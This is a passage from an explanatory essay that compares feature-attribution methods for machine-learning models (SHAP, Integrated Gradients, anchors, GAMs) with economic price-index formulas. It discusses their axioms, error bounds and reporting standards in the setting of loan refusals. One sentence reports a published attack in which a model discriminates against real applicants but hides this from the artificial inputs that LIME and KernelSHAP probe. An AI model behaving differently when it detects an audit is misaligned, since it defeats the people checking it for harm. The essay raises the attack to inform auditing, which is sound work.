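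These groups can disagree even about a linear model. For 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first, while IG with a zero baseline gives (3, 5), which ranks x₂ first. Neither is mistaken, because the gradient measures how fast the output changes with each feature, and IG measures how much each feature's difference from the baseline changes the output. The two can even give a feature opposite signs. If a credit score rises with income, an applicant with below-average income has a positive gradient for income but a negative IG attribution relative to an average baseline.

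Comparing KernelSHAP with IG is a closer parallel to comparing Fisher with Törnqvist, because KernelSHAP and IG both satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity. On the news articles, KernelSHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and IG was much closer to the other gradient methods than to KernelSHAP. That is much less agreement than economists are used to seeing between price indexes, although some of the disagreement could come from different baselines rather than different formulas.

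Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, how they would handle such disagreements. Each saw five pairs of explanations for the defendant model. In about two-thirds of their answers, people judged that the pair mostly or completely disagreed, but the researchers had chosen the pairs to cover a range of agreement, so this doesn't show how common disagreement is. In 86% of responses about why they chose as they did, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When KernelSHAP was one of the two methods in a disagreement, people chose it 67% of the time.

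A price statistician in the same position can at least consult the international manual, and two offices that follow it will usually make the same choice.

### Putting the two fields on one scale

A rank correlation of 0.3 can't be converted into a percentage gap between two indexes. Ranks don't reflect the size of the scores, so two methods could have nearly equal scores but a low rank correlation, or very different scores but a perfect one. An index also has only two features, prices and quantities, so ranking them would reveal little.

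A fairer comparison uses the share of the total that each formula gives to one feature. For the American data, this is the share of the change in log spending that is attributed to prices. For the attribution example, x₁ × x₂² with the input (1, 1), it is the share attributed to x₁.

| Comparison | One formula | Another formula | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spending, linked year by year | Fisher 46.5% | Törnqvist 46.5% | 0.01 |
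| US spending, 2025 directly with 2000 | Fisher 43.5% | Törnqvist 46.1% | 2.5 |
| x₁ × x₂², baseline (0.9, 0.9) | Shapley 33.4% | IG 33.3% | 0.06 |
| x₁ × x₂², baseline (0, 0) | Shapley 50% | IG 33.3% | 16.7 |

The price index figures come from real data, but the attribution figures come from a toy function, so the table can't show how large the gap between rival formulas would be for a trained network. In both fields, most of the gap disappears when the two things being compared are close together, for the same mathematical reason.

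### Why small changes bring the formulas together

Diewert proved in 1978 that the Fisher and Törnqvist indexes approximate each other to the second order around any point where the two periods have the same prices and quantities. At such a point, the two formulas have the same value, slopes and curvature, so if prices and quantities change by about h, the indexes differ by at most order h³. Laspeyres and Paasche match Fisher's slopes but not its curvature, so they differ from Fisher by order h².

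This explains why linking works so well. If we divide a long change into 25 equal steps, an h² gap becomes 625 times smaller at each step, so the total over all 25 steps is 25 times smaller. By the same reasoning, an h³ gap becomes 625 times smaller in total.

The American data fit this quite well. The direct Laspeyres index is 7.0% above Fisher, so linking should reduce the gap to about 0.28%, and the actual gap is 0.26%. The 2.9% gap between Fisher and Törnqvist should fall to about 0.005%, but it actually falls to 0.013%. Real changes don't come in equal steps, and about half of the remaining gap appeared in 2020, when people suddenly changed what they bought.

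Adding more links brings the linked Fisher index closer to the Divisia index for the path that prices and purchases actually took. A direct Fisher index ignores that path, so adding links doesn't close the gap between the direct and linked indexes.

IG and baseline Shapley also agree to the second order if the model is smooth. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods give the same scores for any sum of a multilinear function and functions of single features. Every quadratic is such a sum. Close to the input, a smooth model is a quadratic plus an error that shrinks with the cube of the distance. For x₁ × x₂² with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (1 − h, 1 − h), the gap between the two scores of x₁ is exactly h³/6.

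| Baseline | Baseline Shapley | IG | Gradient times distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5000, 0.5000 | 0.3333, 0.6667 | 1, 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3125, 0.5625 | 0.2917, 0.5833 | 0.5, 1 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.0905, 0.1805 | 0.0903, 0.1807 | 0.1, 0.2 |

Moving the baseline ten times closer makes the gap between Shapley and IG a thousand times smaller. Gradient times distance behaves like the Laspeyres index because it uses the slope at only one end of the comparison. Its gap from the other two methods is of order h², where h is the distance to the baseline.

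An analyst could also link attributions over a series of steps, although the inputs have no actual path to follow. Adding up Shapley scores over 25 equal steps along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives x₁ a score of 0.3336, very close to its IG score.

### Kinks

The h³ rule requires a smooth model. Price indexes are smooth functions of prices and quantities as long as all of these are positive, but ReLU networks have kinks. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), IG gives (1, 0) and baseline Shapley gives (1/2, 1/2). Moving the input a hundred times closer to the zero baseline, to (0.01, 0.03), changes the scores to (0.01, 0) and (0.005, 0.005). The gap between the methods remains the same fraction of the total.

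A closer baseline may not help if there is a kink between it and the input. If the baseline and the input are in the same linear region and none of the routes between them crosses a kink, all the methods agree exactly.

### How much curvature is too much?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that a method's scores can differ from gradient times distance by at most LdM/2, where L is the method's sensitivity to changes in the model, d is the number of features, and M is the maximum curvature. For x₁ × x₂² with both features between 0 and 1, d is 2 and M is 1 + √5, or about 3.24. L is 2 for baseline Shapley with two features, so the bound is about 6.5.

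With a zero baseline, the distance between the Shapley scores (1/2, 1/2) and gradient times distance (1, 2) is 1.6. The bound is correct but four times too large, and it would allow errors several times larger than the output being explained. It also stays the same when the baseline moves closer, because it depends only on the curvature, not the distance.

A further restriction requires a constant L such that if two models' outputs never differ by more than some small amount ε, their scores never differ by more than Lε. Baseline Shapley meets this condition because it uses only the model's outputs. IG uses the gradient and doesn't meet it. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model never changes its output by more than 0.01. With the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, this addition changes each Shapley score by less than 0.01, but it raises IG's score for x₁ by 10 and lowers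 its score for x₂ by 10.

IG's scores differ from gradient times distance by at most half the maximum curvature M, times the length of the line from baseline to input, times the largest change in any one feature. This bound shrinks as the baseline moves closer to the input. For the baseline (0.9, 0.9), the bound is 0.023 and the actual difference is 0.022. The added sine wave doesn't contradict the bound, because a wave that rapid has a maximum curvature of 20,000, which makes the bound large.

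Neither bound is much use for a ReLU network, because the slope jumps at each kink, which makes M infinite. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theory to such networks by smoothing the network slightly and then shrinking the smoothing to zero, but as it shrinks, M and the bound grow without limit. They also cite earlier mathematical and experimental work in which IG and similar methods behaved much like gradient times input on ReLU networks. This is consistent with the strong agreement that Krishna and colleagues found between IG and gradient times input. Disagreement between IG and SHAP on real networks may therefore be far smaller than the bounds allow in some cases, but it has to be measured for each model.

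### Changing the baseline is a different problem

None of these results helps an analyst choose a baseline. A statistician who changes the base year of a Fisher index is still measuring how much consumption grew between 2000 and 2025, so the answer should stay the same, and the circularity test is meant to rule out any inconsistency. But changing the baseline of an attribution changes the question, so the scores should change.

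Changing the baseline can change a score a lot even when every formula agrees. For 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), all methods that satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity give x₁ a score of 3 if the baseline is (0, 0) and −3 if the baseline is (2, 0). A limit on curvature can't reduce this difference, because the model has no curvature.

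## What besides axioms could justify trust in an attribution?

Even with axioms, someone has to choose the baseline, the value function and often the formula, and a different choice can change the scores a lot. The alternatives also have drawbacks, so this section starts with what axioms do well.

### What axioms are good for

An axiom can rule out a bad method without an experiment. For example, the plain gradient misses a rise in output that levels off before the features reach their input values, and completeness rules out that error for every model.

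Axioms also give people something definite to argue about. Without axioms, analysts comparing two heat maps can only say which looks more sensible. If one method satisfies an axiom that the other violates, they can discuss whether they need that property. According to Sarpong and Commey, this turns a dispute that no experiment could settle into a modelling decision.

Economists have long used axioms in this way to study how to divide resources. Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, answers critics of the approach but also describes common mistakes in formulating axioms. He discusses whether the axioms in a theorem are independent, which a researcher can check by dropping each one and looking for another method that satisfies the rest. Lundberg and Lee's claim that symmetry was redundant fails this check, because the rule that always adds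 features in the same order satisfies their other axioms but not symmetry. Thomson also stresses that each axiomatic study belongs to a larger programme. On that view, a uniqueness theorem for SHAP or IG helps to map which properties go together but doesn't settle which method to use.

The theorems cover every model, including those built to deceive, so their generality is less reassuring than it sounds. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP use, so the scores don't reveal the discrimination. Exact SHAP scores for such a model would still satisfy every axiom.

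### Desirable to whom?

Hancox-Li and Kumar object to the word "desirable". Researchers who introduce attribution methods list desirable properties but seldom say for whom, for what purpose or for what kind of data. An explanation that helps a data scientist debug a model may be useless to a customer who can't change the highest-ranked features. A uniqueness theorem makes the choice of method look like a mathematical result, although whoever chose the axioms had already made a value judgement.

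Hancox-Li and Kumar's main example is completeness. In a linear model with independent features, each feature has its own effect and the effects add up. Completeness imposes the same form on models whose features interact. This makes the scores easier to read, but Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that it favors a mathematical ideal over an accurate picture of the interactions. They accept that the ideal suits some purposes, but they also worry that tidy scores inspire too much confidence. They cite research in which many data scientists trusted SHAP's charts but couldn't describe what they showed.

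They are right about uniqueness theorems, but axioms are still worth stating. Critics can dispute a lender's choice of completeness if the lender states it, but not if the lender only shows a chart. The objection does mean that somebody must defend the axioms for each use, and evidence could help. Sarpong and Commey list as an open problem which axioms people endorse and whether methods that satisfy them are more useful.

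### Running the model

The impossibility theorem limits what anyone can learn from the scores alone, but people with access to the model can also run it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then solving it by evaluating the model repeatedly.

Their Theorem 5.1 covers the spurious-features task. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the feature, the feature can rise by up to δ, and a change in output counts as significant if it reaches ε. The test draws n random values from the range, runs the model on each, and rejects the null hypothesis if any output has changed. According to the theorem,

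specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

Specificity is perfect because a model that ignores the feature never shows a change. Sensitivity depends on the limit L. If the output has changed by ε at some value, it can't return to its original level within ε/L on either side of that value, so any query in that interval, which is 2ε/L wide, will detect the change.

For several features at once, the exponent on the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where a watermark might appear, with L = 1, and ask whether raising the pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. They report that roughly 20,000 evaluations give perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity, but their formula gives 88% sensitivity for 20,000 evaluations and requires about 22,000 for 90%.

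The formula also does not account for the edges of the range. If the output changes most when the feature is at its upper limit, half of the interval lies outside the range, where no query can fall. With ten features, the worst case is a corner, where every feature is at a limit, and random testing would then need about 22 million evaluations. A grid avoids this problem. If the tester tries each pixel at rises of about 0.8%, 2.5% and 4.2%, every point in the range is close enough to a query. Testing every combination takes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, evaluations and is certain to detect any such change.

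That is about as much computing as a SHAP explanation takes. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated SHAP from 100 background samples and 500 sets of features, or about 50,000 runs of the network per explanation.

However, the number of evaluations rises steeply with the number of features. With 20 pixels, the grid needs 3.5 billion. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the number needed grows exponentially no matter how the tester chooses the queries. For a test with perfect specificity and 90% sensitivity, their bound implies at least 922 evaluations for ten pixels and about 940,000 for 20. The tester also has to know L. If L were 10 instead of 1, the grid for ten pixels would need about 140 trillion evaluations. Knowing L wouldn't exempt SHAP or IG from the impossibility theorem, though, because the theorem still holds when every model satisfies the same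 limit.

Most of this computation goes into testing every combination of small changes, but many people have narrower questions. Three model evaluations are enough for a question about one pixel, and only one is needed to tell an applicant what the model would have predicted with her utilisation figure corrected.

**For a question this specific, running the model takes less computation and is more reliable than any attribution.** But the applicant depends on the bank to run it, and someone has to decide which change to test. Hancox-Li and Kumar point out that people often can't change one feature without changing others. A query can include those other changes if someone knows what they would be.

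### Simpler models

A lender could instead choose a model that scores describe well. A generalized additive model (GAM) is a sum of one-feature functions, each of which the lender can plot as a curve. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove that marginal SHAP recovers these functions exactly, even when the features are correlated. Conditional SHAP does so only if the features are independent.

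They also work out what SHAP does to other models. Any model can be written as a sum of terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ (pair terms that include i) + ⅓ (triple terms that include i) + …

Each joint term is split equally among its features. A feature can therefore score zero because its shares of several joint terms cancel, and nobody can tell from the scores whether the model has interactions.

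To avoid this, Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which give separate scores to groups of up to n features. In the loan example, the applicant's short credit history and high utilisation added 4 points only in combination. With pairs allowed, and a baseline applicant who has none of the four black marks, the scores are 0 for credit history, 0 for utilisation, 4 for the pair, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. These scores still add up to 9.5, but they also predict the effect of fixing any combination of factors. For example, fixing either credit history or utilisation removes the pair's 4 points.

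Scoring groups of features makes the explanation longer. Ten features have 55 scores if pairs are included and 1,023 if all groups are. Interactions in large groups are also hard to measure. In a test on artificial functions, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but with a reasonable number of samples they could only detect that a seven-way interaction existed.

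A lender might lose little accuracy by avoiding interactions. On four datasets, including German credit records, GAMs without interactions did fairly well against boosted trees, random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the GAM. The nearest-neighbour classifier had very strong interactions but tended to be less accurate than the GAM, so interactions don't always make a model more accurate.

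Günther and colleagues showed that additivity alone doesn't make the scores informative if the curves can be arbitrarily complicated. A GAM is easy to check because the lender can show the whole curve, and the score is a point on it. The curves still describe only the model. Haufe and colleagues warn that GAMs, like linear models, can give weight to suppressors, so a curve for age doesn't show that age is linked to the disease.

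For a neural network, a limit on how fast the gradient can change serves a similar purpose. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient is also informative if it is guaranteed to stay stable around the input, even if not everywhere.

### Building scores from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and the dummy axiom too restrictive. They keep linearity and start from models so simple that the right scores seem obvious. With two features between 0 and 1, their simplest model outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 elsewhere. If a feature's value lies within the rectangle's range for that feature, it gets a positive score equal to the rectangle's length in the other direction. If the rectangle is narrow in x₁ but covers nearly every value of x₂, x₁ gets most of the credit, because the condition on x₂ excludes very little.

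Any continuous model is close to a sum of many small rectangles, each multiplied by the model's output there. Adding up their scores and letting the rectangles shrink gives

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and φ₂ = ∫₀¹ f(y, x₂) dy.

A feature's score is thus the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other feature takes each of its values equally often. Statisticians call this partial dependence. Scoring the rectangles differently produces other existing methods.

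For the model x₁ × x₂² at (1, 1), the scores are 1/3 and 1/2. They don't add up to the model's output of 1, but Taimeskhanov and Garreau gave up completeness on purpose. Giving up the dummy axiom seems worse. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ at the same input, the scores are 1 and 1/2, so a feature that the model ignores gets half as much as the one it uses. Subtracting the model's average output changes the scores to 1/2 and 0, but the reason for subtracting it is to satisfy the dummy axiom.

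The approach also doesn't help with the recourse task. With only one feature there is nothing to average, so the score is the output. The V-shaped function and its upside-down counterpart from the impossibility theorem both output 1 at the input, so both get a score of 1.

The framework's most useful result applies to any linear method whose scores barely change when the model's outputs barely change. By a classical theorem of analysis, each score is then a weighted sum or average of the model's outputs, with weights that can be negative. An analyst can choose the weights to suit a question. For example, a weight of 1 on the output at a slightly higher income and −1 on the current output gives the effect of a small raise. But this is the same as running the model twice and taking the difference, so the justification comes from the question, and the framework's rectangles add nothing to it.

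### Explanations with a guarantee

Some explanations, such as the sufficient sets of features described earlier, are claims that anyone with the model can check. An anchor is a similar rule that uses ranges, such as "credit history under two years and utilisation above 80%". Its precision is the share of cases within those ranges that get the same decision as the applicant. Its coverage is the share of all cases that fall within them.

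Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with 100% precision is informative even for arbitrarily deep decision trees, because the user knows the decision throughout the anchor's ranges. An anchor with lower precision, even 99%, is informative only if the trees' depth is limited. A deep enough tree can have its exceptions anywhere in the ranges, so the applicants a user asks about might all be exceptions. This standard is strict, since a bank with a 99% anchor still knows how often the rule holds for applicants within the ranges, even though it can't be certain of the decision for any one of them.

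A refused applicant can also learn from a perfect anchor that the bank won't approve her until she moves at least one feature outside the range the anchor gives for it, but not whether moving one is enough. She needs a counterfactual explanation to find a change that would reverse the decision.

The guarantee is hard to establish. If a rule leaves 20 yes-or-no features free, there are more than a million combinations to check, and continuous features require a proof about the model. Sampling takes less work but doesn't give certainty. A thousand random cases without an exception show, with 95% confidence, only that exceptions make up less than about 0.3% of cases. A true rule can also be nearly useless if it fixes so many features that it covers almost nobody but the applicant.

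### Testing each use

A bank that refuses thousands of applicants may still want quick scores for all of them. It can then test whether the scores are good enough for their purpose. Haufe and colleagues propose a process in six steps:

1. Find out what users and other affected people need to know.
2. Turn those needs into a formal problem.
3. Design a method to solve it.
4. Analyse the method mathematically.
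5. Test it on data where the right answer is known.
6. Improve secondary qualities such as robustness.

Researchers usually begin at the third step, with an algorithm, and look for uses afterwards.

Sarpong and Commey describe a good example of the fifth step for text classifiers. The tester plants a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and confirms that the trained model relies on it. The tester then checks whether the attribution method ranks that word near the top.

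A lender could run a similar check on its refusal notices. It could take a sample of refused applicants, change the feature that each notice lists first to a typical value for approved applicants, and count how often the model's decision changes. The result would apply only to that model and that kind of change, so the lender would have to repeat the check whenever it retrained the model.

Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that tests with known answers can't cover every realistic situation, and consider them better at exposing failures than at proving success. They recommend seeking agreement among people from several professions on whether the formal problem matches what people wanted to know, because nobody can prove that it does. They don't think it is enough to ask whether explanations help users, and cite a growing number of studies that found no correlation between providing explanations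 and how well people and AI perform together.

### What a statistical office does

A statistical office defends a price index with more than tests. It states what the index is for, publishes the method, often publishes other indexes beside it, and is accountable to someone for the choice. In the RPI dispute, for example, Britain's statisticians published a version without the disputed formula, and a parliamentary committee held their regulator to account.

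Lenders could copy most of this. A refusal notice might be meant to tell applicants which corrections would change the decision, or how they differ from people the lender approved. The lender should state in the notice which purpose it serves.

Committing to a method in advance would also prevent abuse. Haufe and colleagues note that a company obliged to explain its decisions can exploit disagreement among methods to give whatever explanation suits it. Like the chief statistician in Diewert's story, a bank's analysts might need an accepted standard to resist pressure from their superiors.

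Publishing several measures side by side would also work, if each were labeled with what it measures. For the loan applicant, one column could show her Shapley scores and another the effect of fixing each factor alone. Averaging the two columns would be a mistake, because the result would measure neither quantity.

The accountability of a price index is harder to copy, because the index is a single public figure that many people scrutinise. An attribution concerns one applicant and a model that the bank keeps secret, so she can't recalculate her scores. A regulator or auditor with access to the model could do the checking for her, by running the model on a sample of cases and comparing the results with the notices.

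### Guidance in 2026

Haufe and colleagues consider official guidance still too abstract to provide concrete rules for a particular use. They reviewed frameworks including guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, and a German pre-standard on explainability.

The reporting checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026 is more concrete. They offer it as a proposal to authors and reviewers, "not as a community-ratified standard". Its ten items ask for:

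- the model and the output being explained
- what counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed
- the baseline
- the value function, or how the method alters inputs
- the path or sampling design
- the axioms that the method satisfies and violates
- the approximation error and random seeds
- the results of a sanity check, such as randomising the model's weights
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
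- the known failures that might apply

This would prevent many of the misunderstandings described earlier. Two analysts who had filled it in could see at once whether their scores differed because of the formula, the baseline or the definition of a feature. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking all of these and the approximation error before saying that two methods disagree.

None of the ten items covers the decision the scores will be used for. In one worked example, a lender explains a credit-risk model with 14 features by comparing each applicant with 1,000 others. It reports an infidelity of 0.012 under small random noise and warns that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. A lender could report all of this accurately and still send the notice that left out credit history and utilisation, the two factors whose correction would have helped the applicant most. An eleventh item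 could cover the intended use and the result of running the model on the changes relevant to that use.
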